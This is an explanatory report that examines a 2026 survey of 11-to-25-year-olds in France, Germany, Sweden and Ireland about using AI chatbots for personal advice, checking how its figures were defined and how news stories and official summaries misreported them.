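# The 2026 CNIL and Groupe VYV survey of young Europeans who confide in AI chatbots

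## Who ran the survey, and what did they publish?

The polling firm Ipsos BVA carried out the survey in January 2026 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. It found that 48% of people aged 11 to 25 in France use AI chatbots to talk about intimate and personal subjects. The shares in the other three countries were all higher, but news reports often present the French figure, rounded to "half", as a finding about young Europeans.

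Two French institutions commissioned the survey: the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the country's data protection authority, and Groupe VYV, a mutual health insurer that also provides care. The results appeared in Ipsos BVA's slide report *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), or "The impact of uses of AI on the mental health of young Europeans". The word "impact" overstates what the method can show, because Ipsos BVA ran only one round of questions. The answers can record what young people do with AI and how they feel, but cannot show that one causes the other.

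### The commissioners and the pollster

France created the CNIL by a law of January 1978 to protect the personal data that public bodies and companies hold. It is independent of the government. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), a 2004 law widened its powers to investigate and fine, and since 2018 it has enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. In 2025 it had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million, and it received 20,150 complaints. It imposed almost €487 million in fines that year, nearly all of it on Google and the clothing retailer Shein for breaking the rules on cookies.

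The CNIL's work increasingly concerns AI. The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and the French government wants the CNIL to enforce the ban on certain AI systems, warn when AI threatens fundamental rights, and supervise the market for many high-risk systems, for example in employment and migration. Parliament still had to confirm these roles when the annual report came out in May 2026. The CNIL's strongest basis for overseeing chatbots is its older role of protecting personal data. When someone writes to a chatbot about panic attacks or a break-up, the company that runs the service receives very sensitive personal data.

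That explains the questions about privacy. The questions about mental health have more to do with the CNIL's interest in children and its duty to lead public debate, which is separate from enforcement. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, names the protection of minors as one of the three subjects that occupied it most in 2025, along with data breaches and AI, and it is one of the four strands of the CNIL's strategic plan for 2025 to 2028. As part of this work, the CNIL has published a manga about online risks and an app for 10-to-15-year-olds, and has sent about ten formal notices to organisations after checking how they handle minors' data. When Denis testified to a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok, she spoke of both the platform's mass collection of data and the psychological effects of capturing young people's attention, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. The duty to lead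 public debate comes from a 2016 law, which covers the social and ethical questions that digital technology raises. *Évènement air 2026*, the CNIL's web page for a public debate it holds, cites this duty as the reason for the event. The CNIL has used opinion polls for this purpose before, commissioning one on social media accounts that outlive their owners and another on the age at which children get a telephone.

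The CNIL describes Groupe VYV as the leading mutual group in health and social protection in France. A French *mutuelle* is a non-profit insurer with elected leaders, and its main business is to top up what the state health insurance pays. Mutuals as a whole cover 32 million people and run more than 2,900 care and support services, according to *Santé mentale des jeunes de l'Hexagone aux Outre-mer*, Institut Montaigne's study of young people's mental health in mainland and overseas France.

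VYV therefore has its own interest in the answers. It both insures and treats young people, so it matters to the group if they take their troubles to a chatbot before, or instead of, seeing a doctor or psychologist. VYV also uses generative AI itself. Its *Guide d'utilisation de l'IA générative* (2024) is a handbook for employees on the technology's benefits, risks and good use.

Groupe VYV and the CNIL, which commissioned the survey, summarised it in a four-page infographic, *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026). They conclude that health organisations and regulators must do more to prevent harm and support young people. Groupe VYV is a health organisation and the CNIL is a regulator, so they were arguing for more of their own work. The CNIL was also complaining in its annual report at the time that its duties had grown without a matching increase in staff. None of this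 makes the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to look at which results the commissioners chose to put forward and how they worded them.

Ipsos BVA's health and public affairs department did the polling, and its director, Etienne Mercier, reviewed the report. The firm says that it followed ISO 20252, the international standard for market, social and opinion research. The standard covers how a firm carries out and documents its work, and following it does not guarantee that a sample represents the population.

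### AI*me and the timeline

The survey is part of AI\*me, a joint programme of Groupe VYV and the CNIL on young people and conversational AI, with the slogan "Ensemble pour une IA de confiance" (roughly, "Together for trustworthy AI"). The CNIL says the programme aims to better understand the relationships young people build with AI and the possible effects on their mental health. The January survey mostly covers the relationships.

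Ipsos BVA collected the answers from 9 to 26 January 2026. The cover of the slide report is dated March 2026, but the footers inside are dated January or February, so readers may see the survey dated to any of the three months. The commissioners released the results on Tuesday 5 May. *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), a Reuters story published that day, opened with the claim that nearly one in two young people in Europe had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

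A month later, on 5 June, the CNIL and Groupe VYV presented the survey to experts, youth representatives and policymakers at a session of the Council of Europe's committee on human rights in biomedicine and health. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU. Its summary of the session, *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026), puts the share of young people who use conversational AI in several European countries at "over 90%". This is another figure that doesn't match the slides, where only Germany is above 90%, at 92%, and the other three countries are between 86% and 89%.

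On 18 November 2026 the two partners published a booklet, *La Voix des jeunesses* ("The voice of young people"). According to the CNIL's announcement, it combines the European survey with personal testimonies and expert contributions to shed light on mental health and privacy. The partners had already released the two figures in the announcement, 48% and 64%, in May. Only one of the survey slides quotes respondents. It lists what some French respondents wrote under "other" when Ipsos BVA asked what they considered their AI tool to be. One wrote "father figure", another "private tutor", and a third described a robot with an answer to everything.

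### How Ipsos BVA built the sample

Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25: 1,000 each in France, Germany and Sweden, and 800 in Ireland. It drew them from its online access panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It set quotas so that each national sample matched the country's population of that age by gender, age and region. It also set quotas for town size in France, Germany and Sweden, and for the occupation of the household's main adult in France only. (The infographic also lists a town-size quota for Ireland, but the slide report does not.) The quotas keep a sample from having, for example, too many girls or too many Parisians, but they cannot correct for traits without a quota, such as a liking for life online.

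Each sample represents its own country. Germany has many times Ireland's population but only 200 more respondents, so pooling the 3,800 answers without adjusting for population would greatly overrepresent young Irish people. Ipsos BVA did not publish a pooled figure, so the "half of young Europeans" in the headlines is not a result from the slides.

### Which chatbots, and a percentage of whom?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI made for any task, from correcting an essay to discussing a quarrel. An AI companion is a chatbot designed as a friend, partner or character, or treated as one by its user. Character.AI, where people talk with invented personalities, is a well-known service built for this purpose. Speakers at the Council of Europe session insisted on distinguishing general-purpose chatbots, AI companions and specialised health and well-being apps, because each raises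 different concerns.

The questionnaire is about general-purpose chatbots. Ipsos BVA asked about "AI tools" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. The list ended in "etc.", so a respondent who had a companion app in mind could also have said yes, and the published results have no breakdown by product. Ipsos BVA also asked French respondents whether they sometimes regarded their AI tool as a friend, a confidant or even a lover. A respondent can answer yes to that about ChatGPT, so the distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companion apps depends partly on how a person uses the program.

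Ipsos BVA based its French percentages on three main groups: all 1,000 respondents, the 859 who use AI tools, and the 475 who have used AI for personal or intimate problems. The 48% is a share of all 1,000. The survey's other much-quoted number, the 64% who see AI as a "life adviser", is a share of the 475. That is about 304 people, or roughly 30% of all the French respondents.

In its heading for the 64% figure, the infographic describes it as the share of young French people who consider AI a life adviser, and it gives the base of 475 only in a note lower down the page. The CNIL worded the figure correctly in November, as a share of those who ask AI for personal advice. The infographic also lists the 36% who use AI to feel heard without judgement next to the 51% who think AI can help a person feel better. These two figures are not comparable, because the 36% is a share of the 475 and the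 51% is a share of all 1,000 respondents.

Reuters made a different mistake by attributing the answers of the 1,000 French respondents to all 3,800 people surveyed. It reported that 51% find it easy to discuss their problems with a chatbot, compared with 49% for health professionals and 37% for psychologists. In each of the other countries, the share for AI was 56% or 57%.

### What is public, and for which countries

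The public can download the slide report and the infographic from the CNIL's website. The slide report contains only some of the results. Its 38 slides are numbered from 1 to 85, with gaps, and they show results for only 15 questions, although the question numbers run up to 26. Some of the missing numbers may belong to questions that Ipsos BVA dropped before the fieldwork, but others clearly produced data. One slide gives the share of people who use AI to talk about intimate and personal subjects among respondents who have used AI for more than six months, but no slide shows how many respondents have used it that long. The infographic gives part of the missing information: three in five users started more than a year ago.

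What remains is much fuller for France than for the other countries.

| Subject | Countries with published results |
|---|---|
| Use of AI tools, and 16 particular uses | All four |
| Personal-use figure | All four |
| Anxiety, from a seven-question screening test (the GAD-7) | All four |
| How easy it is to talk about problems with friends, parents, professionals or AI | All four |
| Knowing what happens to information given to AI | All four, but only in the infographic |
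| Personal use by age, gender and occupation | France |
| How often respondents use AI for personal matters, and why | France |
| Seeing AI as a friend, confidant or psychologist | France |
| Trust in AI, and its perceived benefits and risks | France |
| Reaction if AI disappeared tomorrow | France |

On most of the four-country slides, Ipsos BVA marks which results differ significantly from the French one. It reports no such tests among the other three countries, for example between Germany and Sweden. The slides and infographic include no explanation of why CNIL and Groupe VYV chose those three for comparison.

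Neither fuller tables for the four countries nor the individual answers appear to be public. Outside researchers can therefore see that personal use is more common in Germany than in France, but they cannot check whether German 11-year-olds account for the gap, or whether young Germans give the same reasons as young French people for confiding in a chatbot.

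## How many young people confide in chatbots, and what was counted?

Ipsos BVA describes 48% of respondents in France, 54% in Sweden, 62% in Ireland and 63% in Germany as using AI tools to talk about intimate and personal subjects. These are shares of all respondents, including those who never use AI. Only France is below half, so "nearly one in two young Europeans" is too low even for the people the firm questioned.

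### All four countries together

The published percentages are enough to work out a combined figure. They correspond to about 480 people in France, 630 in Germany, 540 in Sweden and 496 in Ireland. That makes 2,146 of the 3,800 respondents, or 56%. (The exact French number appears to be 475, the base the firm gives for its follow-up questions, but using it still gives 56%.)

This simple count overrepresents young Irish people, so it is better to weight each country by its number of young people. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema printed a Eurostat table of children under 15 in each EU country in 2014. Those children were 12 to 26 years old in January 2026, nearly the survey's age group. France had 12.2 million of them, Germany 10.6 million and Ireland 1.0 million. If the survey's percentages hold for them, about 5.9 million in France, 6.7 million in Germany and 0.6 million in Ireland use AI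 in this way, which is 13.2 million out of 23.8 million, or 55%. Adding Sweden would hardly change the result, because it has far fewer young people than France or Germany and its figure, 54%, is close to the average.

These numbers are rough because they don't account for migration since 2014, and Germany in particular has taken in many young people. But even two million more young people in Germany would only raise the combined figure to 56%.

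So the best estimate for these four countries is a little over half. That figure can't be extended to Europe as a whole, because the survey left out every country in the south and east of the EU, including Spain, Italy and Poland, and because France, Germany and Ireland together had only about 30% of the EU's under-15s in 2014.

The share of young people who use AI at all varies much less between countries, from 86% in France to 87% in Sweden, 89% in Ireland and 92% in Germany, with an overall figure of 88%. The low French figure for personal use therefore has little to do with how many young people have tried a chatbot. Among respondents who use AI, about 55% in France use it for personal matters, compared with 62% in Sweden, 68% in Germany and 70% in Ireland.

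French respondents report an average of 7.2 out of 16 possible uses of AI, compared with 7.7 in Sweden and 8.5 in both Germany and Ireland. This lower overall use accounts for some of the gap in personal use, but probably not all of it. The French percentages are on average 7 points below the German ones for the 12 uses unrelated to personal problems, and more than 11 points below for the four personal uses.

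### The four uses behind the 48%

The 48% comes from a question in which Ipsos BVA showed respondents a list of 16 things and asked whether they ever use AI tools to do each one. Most of the items are about school, work and leisure, such as improving a text, revising for an exam or finding tips for video games. Four are about personal problems, and all four concern advice rather than confiding.

| Do you ever use AI to give you advice… | France | Germany | Sweden | Ireland |
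|---|---|---|---|---|
| when you are stressed | 35% | 44% | 39% | 45% |
| when you have problems with people close to you (family, friends, boyfriend or girlfriend) | 33% | 45% | 36% | 43% |
| when you feel sad, angry or bad in your head | 32% | 42% | 35% | 43% |
| on handling conflicts (quarrels with people close to you, harassment, insults online) | 26% | 41% | 33% | 38% |
| **Personal-use figure** | **48%** | **63%** | **54%** | **62%** |

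The slides do not show how the firm got from these four rows to the personal-use figure. It appears to have counted everyone who said yes to at least one of them. There is good evidence for this inference. The slide with the 48% cites the same question as the list of 16 uses, and the infographic by Groupe VYV and CNIL puts only these four uses under the heading "to talk about intimate and personal subjects".

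The 48% figure for France cannot be the share who said yes to at least three of the four uses. The four French percentages add up to 126, so the 1,000 respondents said yes about 1,260 times, and at most 420 of them, or 42%, could have said yes three or more times. Requiring at least two yeses could produce 48%, but nothing in the slides suggests that the firm did this. The firm could also have included a fifth use, chatting with AI for fun, to which 37% of French respondents said yes, but it lists that use under a separate heading about conversation and self-expression.

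If the 48% covers everyone who said yes to at least one of the four items, those people said yes to between two and three items on average. The average is 2.6 or 2.7 in each of the four countries. Young Germans are more likely than young French people to ask AI for this kind of advice, but those who ask seem to ask about a similar range of problems.

This also means most of the 48% probably did more than ask for a single tip before an exam. But the four items overlap considerably. A teenager who asks a chatbot what to do after a bad argument with a parent could truthfully say yes to all four based on that one conversation. The question also has no time limit, so the conversation could have happened last week or a year ago.

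### Is asking for advice the same as confiding?

In the survey, 48% of young French people said that they sometimes get advice from AI when they are stressed, upset or in conflict with someone. The slides report this result in two other ways, neither of which respondents had agreed to. One slide says that 48% "use AI tools to talk about intimate and personal subjects", while others say that 48% "have already used AI to solve their personal or intimate problems".

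Asking for advice often requires confiding. A chatbot can't give much useful advice about a break-up unless the user describes it. But someone can ask how to fall asleep before an exam, or how to reply to an insult online, and reveal almost nothing. The survey counts that person the same way as someone who writes to ChatGPT every night about a parent's drinking.

The four items also miss some confidences. Young people who tell a chatbot a secret without wanting advice may have said no to all four. The list of 16 uses does not include sexuality or the body, although many people would call these the most intimate subjects. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about contraception, but is not upset and has not quarrelled with anyone, would not be counted in the 48%.

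One follow-up question came closer to measuring confiding in the strict sense. Ipsos BVA asked the 475 French personal users to tick the reasons that best explained why they turn to AI, and 35% ticked "to talk about things you tell no one". That is about 166 people, or 17% of all the French respondents. This figure is best treated as a minimum, since others may tell AI such things without regarding it as a main reason for using it. A French survey from the same month with a narrower definition also produced a much lower figure than 48%. In *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?*, written for the research centre CRÉDOC, Hoibian (2026) reported that 22% of people aged 15 to 24 use AI as psychological support, a friend or a lover.

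It is therefore fair to summarize the 48% as nearly half of young people in France asking AI for advice about their feelings or relationships. Nearly half may also confide in AI, but the survey did not measure how many do.

### How often they do it

Ipsos BVA also asked how often people use AI for school or work, for leisure, and "to talk to it about your personal or intimate life, ask for advice". It published the answers only for France, and only as shares of the 859 respondents who use AI. The last column below gives them as shares of all 1,000 respondents, calculated by multiplying each published share by 0.859 and adding the people who do not use AI.

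| Talks to AI about personal life or asks for advice | Of the 859 who use AI | Of all 1,000 French respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 7% | 6% |
| Once a day | 9% | 8% |
| A few times a week | 17% | 15% |
| A few times a month | 15% | 13% |
| Once a month | 6% | 5% |
| Less often | 12% | 10% |
| Never | 34% | 29% |
| Does not use AI | – | 14% |

About 14% of young people in France talk to AI about their personal lives every day, and 28% do so at least once a week. For anyone worried about dependence, these figures are more useful than the 48%, which combines daily users with people who have asked once or twice.

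Almost as many AI users turn to it every day for personal matters (16%) as for leisure (17%), but 34% never use it for personal matters, compared with 18% who never use it for leisure. Use for school and work is much more common, with 27% using AI for them every day and 58% at least once a week.

If 34% of AI users never talk to AI about personal matters, the other 66%, about 567 people, do so at least occasionally. They make up 57% of all French respondents, but the survey also gives a figure of 48% for what looks like the same behaviour. At least 90 or so respondents must have said in answer to one question that they talk to AI about their personal lives or ask it for advice, but said no to all four kinds of advice in the other.

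The most likely reason is that the frequency question is broader. It covers talking as well as seeking advice, and any personal subject rather than four situations. Because the words "ask for advice" come after a comma, some respondents may have thought of advice about anything, such as which course to take or what to buy a friend.

The answer options probably matter too. Respondents could only answer yes or no to each of the 16 uses, while the frequency scale included "less often" than once a month. Someone who has asked AI about a personal problem twice in their life might answer no on the list but choose "less often" on the scale. About 10% of all French respondents chose "less often", which is close to the 9-point gap between the two figures. This can't be the whole explanation, because the firm's breakdown of the 475 personal users includes a column for occasional users, so at least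 some of them are already in the 48%. Without a published table that crosses the two questions, nobody outside the firm can say how much each reason contributes.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 57% counts everyone who ever confides in a chatbot, loosely defined, while the 48% counts those who ask one for advice in at least one of four situations. Only the 48% has equivalents for Germany, Sweden and Ireland, so it is more useful for comparing countries. No figure has been published for how many young Germans talk to AI about their personal lives every day.

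### How the figures changed in the retelling

Most people who have heard of the survey will have seen its results in a news story or an official summary, and several of the figures reported there differ from those in the survey itself.

The most common mistake was presenting French results as European ones. The table compares some of the French figures that Reuters reported as results for the whole sample with the actual combined shares, calculated from the four national percentages in the same way as the 56% above.

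| | As Reuters gave it | All 3,800 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Find it easy to talk about their problems with AI | 51% | 55% |
| … with a health professional | 49% | 47% |
| … with a psychologist | 37% | 36% |
| … with friends | 68% | 65% |
| … with parents | 61% | 59% |
| Score 10 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety test | 28% | 31% |

The differences are all small, but they all make the situation look milder than it is. In the story, AI leads health professionals by only 2 points, compared with 8 across the whole sample and 14 in Germany. The story also described the subject of these conversations as "mental health and personal issues", but the question was about "your problems", which could include trouble with homework or money.

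Other mistakes come from confusing one group of respondents with another. Reuters attributed the "life adviser" and "confidant" answers to more than three in five "users", just after reporting that about 90% of those surveyed had used AI. A reader would take this to mean three in five of that 90%. But Ipsos BVA put the question only to the 475 French personal users, not to the other 384 French users, some of whom might have given the same answers. Those who said "life adviser" make up 35% of all French AI users.

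The infographic has a similar problem in the opposite direction. Under a list of opinions about AI, Groupe VYV and CNIL state that the base is the 475 young people who use AI for personal advice. The list shows that 51% think AI can help a person feel better, 50% that it can give more confidence, and 34% that it gives better advice than humans. But in the slides, these are the answers of all 1,000 French respondents. Among the 475 personal users, the figures are 73%, 68% and 51%. Anyone who relies on the infographic's note will therefore underestimate this group's agreement with the three opinions by about 20 points. The slides also show that 31% of the other 525 respondents think AI can help a person feel better. Combining this with 73% of the 475 gives 51% overall, which confirms that the slides have the right base.

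The pollster's own slides may have encouraged some of this confusion. Ipsos BVA labels one column "all young French people" in a table that covers only the 475. In the title of its slide on frequency, it says that nearly a third of young French people talk to AI about their personal lives at least once a week, and that more than one in four use AI daily for school or work. Both figures are shares of AI users. Among all young French respondents, 28% talk to AI about their personal lives at least once a week, compared with 33% of AI users, and 23% use it daily for school or work.

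Some retellings added comparisons that respondents never made. The Next Web's *Half of young Europeans turn to AI to talk about intimate matters*, an opinion piece on a technology news site, drew on the Reuters story and concluded that 51% of Europe's young people find a machine easier to talk to than a human professional. The firm had asked separately whether each kind of listener was easy to talk to. Someone who finds it easy to talk to both a chatbot and a doctor is therefore counted in both the 51% for AI and the 49% for health professionals. The published results do not show how many people find the chatbot easier. The article also called talking to AI (51%) "comparable" to talking to friends (68%) but "substantially easier" than talking to a health professional (49%), although the first gap is 17 percentage points and the second is 2.

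The European rate of personal use, 48%, is about four times the rate of one in eight among young Americans. The same article described it as "an order of magnitude higher", which would mean ten times. The comparison is also doubtful because the American figure was for advice on mental health specifically, while the European one includes advice on quarrels and online insults.

Two official summaries also describe a trend, which the survey can't show because it asked its questions only once. The Council of Europe described young people as "increasingly" seeking advice on personal and health issues, and Groupe VYV and CNIL put the results under the heading "rapidly growing uses". Use may well be growing quickly, but other evidence would be needed to show that. The Council of Europe also put AI use at "over 90%", when the combined share is 88%, and it mentioned health issues, although the only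 health items among the survey's 16 uses are those on stress and low mood.

Even the CNIL's November announcement opens by describing nearly one young person in two as "confiding" in an AI about intimate subjects, without mentioning France. The announcement does give the right groups for the 48% and the 64%.

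## Which young people do this, and what do they say they get from it?

Ipsos BVA published most of its breakdowns for France alone, so the figures here are French unless the text names another country. Personal use rises with age, is about equally common among boys and girls, and is far more common among anxious respondents. Personal users most often say they turn to AI because it is always available. Many see it as a confidant or a friend, though few without reservation, and hardly any AI users say they would feel lonelier if it disappeared.

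### Age, gender and occupation

About a third of 11- and 12-year-olds ask AI for advice on personal matters, compared with 61% of people aged 23 to 25. The last column of the table shows the personal-use figure divided by the share who use AI at all.

| Age | Use AI tools | Use AI for personal matters | Personal users as a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 66% | 35% | 53% |
| 13–14 | 82% | 40% | 49% |
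| 15–16 | 92% | 38% | 41% |
| 17–18 | 94% | 56% | 60% |
| 19–20 | 93% | 54% | 58% |
| 21–22 | 89% | 51% | 57% |
| 23–25 | 88% | 61% | 69% |

The biggest change comes between ages 15–16 and 17–18, when personal use rises from 38% to 56%. Anxiety may be part of the reason, since the share of respondents who score 10 or more on the GAD-7 also rises between those ages, from 18% to 34%. Access to AI can't explain the increase, because nearly everyone in both groups already uses it.

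Personal use is lower among the youngest mainly because a third of them don't use AI. Those who do are at least as likely as 15- and 16-year-olds to ask it for personal advice (53% against 41% in the table), though the difference could be chance because each two-year age band has only about 130 respondents. The figures don't support the idea that children start by using AI for homework and only later ask it for personal advice.

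The figure rises from 37% among pupils in primary and lower secondary school to 46% in upper secondary school, 55% among students and 61% among young people in the workforce. If the sample has equal numbers at each year of age, slightly more than half of the personal users are 19 or older. The habit doesn't seem to become less common after 25. In the CRÉDOC survey, Hoibian found emotional relationships with AI slightly more common at ages 25 to 39 (25%) than at 15 to 24 (22%).

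Gender makes almost no difference, with 49% of boys and 47% of girls using AI for personal matters.

### Anxious respondents

Among respondents who screen positive on the GAD-7 (a score of 10 or more), 68% use AI for personal matters. A positive screen calls for further assessment and is not a diagnosis. The slides don't give the figure for the other respondents, but it works out to about 40%. About 280 of the 1,000 respondents screen positive, and 68% of them is 190 people, which leaves about 290 personal users among the other 720.

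In their infographic, Groupe VYV and CNIL ask whether AI is the new confidant of the most vulnerable and isolated. Anxious young people are clearly overrepresented among personal users, but about three in five personal users score below the anxiety threshold. The published results include no measure of isolation, so they can't show whether isolated young people are also overrepresented.

Age explains little of the gap between 68% and 40%. Older respondents are more anxious and more likely to use AI for personal matters, so the two would be somewhat linked even if anxiety made no difference. But if personal use depended only on age, the gap would be about 5 points instead of 28, based on the published age figures.

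The wording of the question probably matters more. The personal-use figure covers four uses, two of which are asking for advice when stressed and asking for advice when feeling sad, angry or bad. People who are rarely stressed or sad have few occasions to do either, so some link with anxiety is almost inevitable. The firm has not published the four uses separately by anxiety level, so it is unclear whether anxious respondents also ask AI about quarrels more often.

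Anxious respondents also use AI more in general. They report an average of 8.8 of the 16 uses, a third more than the average of about 6.6 among the others. But their rate of personal use is about 70% higher, so general enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to fully explain that difference.

The gap is smaller when respondents are grouped by how they say they feel. Among the 16% who say they don't feel good in their daily lives, 57% use AI for personal matters, compared with about 46% of those who say they feel good. This may be partly because one in five of those who say they feel good also screens positive for anxiety. Neither comparison shows cause and effect.

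### Who is easy to talk to?

Ipsos BVA asked all respondents how easy they find it to talk about their problems with each of eight kinds of listener. The table shows the share who answered "very easy" or "fairly easy". The last column covers respondents currently seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, some of whom are also in one of the two anxiety columns.

| Easy to talk to about problems | All | GAD-7 score below 10 | Screen-positive | In psychological care |
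|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 68% | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Parents | 61% | 71% | 36% | 53% |
| AI tools | 51% | 49% | 58% | 62% |
| A health professional, such as a family doctor | 49% | 54% | 38% | 68% |
| Brothers and sisters | 48% | 53% | 37% | 56% |
| Other trusted adults | 48% | 52% | 37% | 51% |
| A psychologist | 37% | 35% | 42% | 74% |
| Teachers | 27% | 31% | 18% | 31% |

AI comes first among screen-positive respondents, but its 3-point lead over friends is too small to mean much in a group of about 280 people, so the two are best treated as level. AI's leads over parents (22 points), family doctors (20) and psychologists (16) are much more reliable.

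That lead mostly reflects how much harder anxious respondents find it to talk to parents and friends. The share who find parents easy to talk to is 35 points lower among anxious respondents than among the others, and the share for friends is 19 points lower, while the share for AI is 9 points higher. Psychologists are the only other listeners whom anxious respondents are more likely than the others to find easy to talk to.

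Respondents in care rate both psychologists and AI well above average. They rank psychologists and friends joint first at 74%, followed by health professionals at 68% and AI at 62%. These figures show no sign that young people who are comfortable with a chatbot avoid therapists. But the 74% for psychologists doesn't prove that therapy makes talking easier, because people who dislike talking to psychologists are less likely to be seeing one. The firm has not published how many respondents are in care, or how many of them use AI for personal matters.

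The low overall score for psychologists, 37%, also needs some caution because it includes answers from respondents who have never met a psychologist and could only guess what talking to one would be like.

The results by age follow the same pattern as those by anxiety. Between 49% and 53% of respondents find AI easy to talk to at every age from 11 to 25. Between ages 11–12 and 21–22, the share who find their parents easy to talk to falls from 85% to 38%, and the share for friends falls from 81% to 51%. AI overtakes parents at 19–20 and draws level with friends at 21–22. Among young people in the workforce, 53% find AI easy to talk to, compared with 49% for friends and 48% for parents.

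More girls find it easy to talk to AI (53%) than to a health professional (42%). Among boys, the order is reversed, with 50% finding it easy to talk to AI and 56% to a health professional. Girls and boys differ less in their personal use of AI.

AI scores slightly higher in the other three countries than in France, with 56% in Sweden and 57% in Germany and Ireland. Friends come first in all four countries, but their lead over AI is 9 points in Sweden and 6 or 7 in Germany and Ireland, compared with 17 in France. If the columns on the slide follow the firm's usual order of countries, AI is ahead of parents in Germany, by 57% to 55%.

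### Why they turn to AI

The firm gave the 475 personal users a list of ten reasons for turning to AI, and they chose an average of 3.2 each. In the table, "daily" and "occasional" describe how often users turn to AI for personal problems.

| Reason | All 475 | GAD-7 score below 10 | Screen-positive | Daily users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is always available to answer | 51% | 53% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
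| It is easier than talking to a real person | 40% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 36% |
| For fun | 38% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| To feel heard without judgement | 36% | 32% | 41% | 50% | 25% |
| To talk about things you tell no one | 35% | 31% | 43% | 44% | 28% |
| To compare its advice with that of family and friends | 30% | 33% | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| To understand your emotions | 28% | 21% | 39% | 39% | 29% |
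| To feel good or calm down | 28% | 25% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| Seeing a psychologist costs too much | 19% | 14% | 27% | 29% | 10% |
| You don't dare see a psychologist | 16% | 12% | 22% | 23% | 16% |

Availability is the most common reason, but daily and occasional users choose it about equally often, as they do fun. They differ most on feeling heard without judgement, which half of daily users chose, compared with a quarter of occasional users. Convenience may be enough to get someone to try a chatbot with a personal problem, but daily users are much more likely to want a sympathetic listener. So are anxious users, who are nearly twice as likely as the others to say that AI helps them understand their emotions.

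Among personal users, 38% turn to AI for fun and 28% to feel good or calm down, and respondents could choose both. Reuters described chatbots as a growing source of emotional support, which fits only some of these answers.

The 40% who find AI easier than a real person number about 190, or 19% of all French respondents. This figure is the closest the published results come to a direct comparison between AI and people, though respondents didn't specify which person they had in mind.

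Relatively few personal users say they turn to AI because they can't afford a psychologist or don't dare see one. At least 65% chose neither reason. Cost is a more common reason among those who may need help most, cited by 27% of users who screened positive and 29% of daily users. The survey's list of reasons doesn't include waiting times for appointments, although access to care is a problem in France. Hoibian notes that almost a quarter of psychiatrists' posts in public hospitals are vacant.

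The users in Hoibian's survey gave similar explanations. They valued being able to say anything without judgement and getting an answer in the middle of the night, and some wanted to spare their friends their smaller worries. They were also more likely than other people to report tension and conflict with those close to them, which could explain why some prefer a listener outside those relationships.

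### Adviser, confidant, friend or psychologist?

Ipsos BVA also asked the same 475 people how they see the AI tools they use. The figures for daily and occasional users come from the infographic.

| Sometimes regard AI as | Yes, totally | Yes, partly | Not at all | Total yes | Total yes, daily users | Total yes, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life adviser | 15% | 49% | 36% | 64% | 82% | 57% |
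| A confidant | 16% | 45% | 39% | 61% | 81% | 47% |
| A friend | 15% | 39% | 46% | 54% | 77% | 36% |
| A psychologist | 14% | 32% | 54% | 46% | 70% | 31% |
| A lover | 8% | 12% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 14% |

Much of each total comes from people who answered "partly". For each role, only 14% to 16% of personal users say that AI is totally an adviser, confidant, friend or psychologist to them, or 7% to 8% of all French respondents.

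The answer scale also favours a yes, because it offers two ways to agree and only one to disagree, "no, not at all". A respondent who thinks of ChatGPT as a tool but once found it comforting can't choose "not really", so would naturally answer "partly". The question also asks whether this ever happens, so one occasion is enough for a yes. Many of the 54% who see AI as a friend may therefore have meant little more than that they sometimes see it that way to some extent.

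More than three-quarters of daily users regard AI as a friend and 70% regard it as a psychologist, about twice the shares among occasional users. The daily group includes at most about 137 people, the number of AI users who say they talk to it about their personal lives every day. Treating a chatbot as a friend could lead people to use it more, or using it daily could make it feel like a friend.

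The 20% who sometimes regard AI as a lover are about 95 people, or nearly one in ten of all French respondents. This is probably the least reliable figure in the table, because a few joking or careless answers have a larger effect on a rare response. Hoibian found that these respondents are no more likely than average to be single or to live alone.

Another 43% said yes to "other", and their comments are mostly unromantic. One respondent compared AI to an unlimited library, another compared it to a colleague who helps with difficult tasks, and a third wrote that it was just a robot, as in films. A few comments sound closer to attachment, including one that described "a person outside my life who understands me".

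### What they believe about AI

About half of all French respondents think AI can help a person feel better or gain self-confidence, and a third think it gives better advice than humans. Thirty-nine percent think AI is more intelligent than humans, 32% think it can understand human emotions, and 21% think it is never wrong.

Personal users are more positive on every point. The gap is especially wide on emotions, where 50% of them think AI can understand what humans feel, compared with 16% of other respondents. 30% of personal users think AI is never wrong, compared with 13% of the others. That belief is worrying in someone who asks a chatbot how to deal with harassment or a family conflict.

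More respondents agree that using AI can isolate them from others (55%) than that it can help a person feel better (51%), and 47% think it can weaken their well-being. They also agree more strongly about isolation, with 17% agreeing completely, compared with 7% for feeling better. Respondents can consistently agree with all these statements because they concern what AI can do. The answers don't measure how AI has affected anyone.

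Respondents were divided on whether confiding in AI has more advantages, more risks or as many of each, with 30% to 37% choosing each answer. Among personal users, 47% see more advantages than risks, while 44% of the other respondents see more risks. Most young people trust AI to give effective and reliable advice on personal matters, though more trust it partly (51%) than totally (18%). They have less trust in its confidentiality.

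### If AI disappeared tomorrow

A section heading in the slide report refers to a "strong emotional attachment" to AI tools. The best test of that claim comes from the 859 French AI users, whom Ipsos BVA asked how they would react if AI no longer existed from tomorrow.

| Reaction if AI disappeared | Share of the 859 AI users |
|---|---|
| It would hardly affect me | 29% |
| It would bother me a bit, but I'd soon get used to it | 42% |
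| I'd be really disappointed, because many things would be less easy | 22% |
| I'd be stressed or lost, because I rely on AI a lot every day | 5% |
| I'd feel lonelier, because I often talk to AI when things are bad | 2% |

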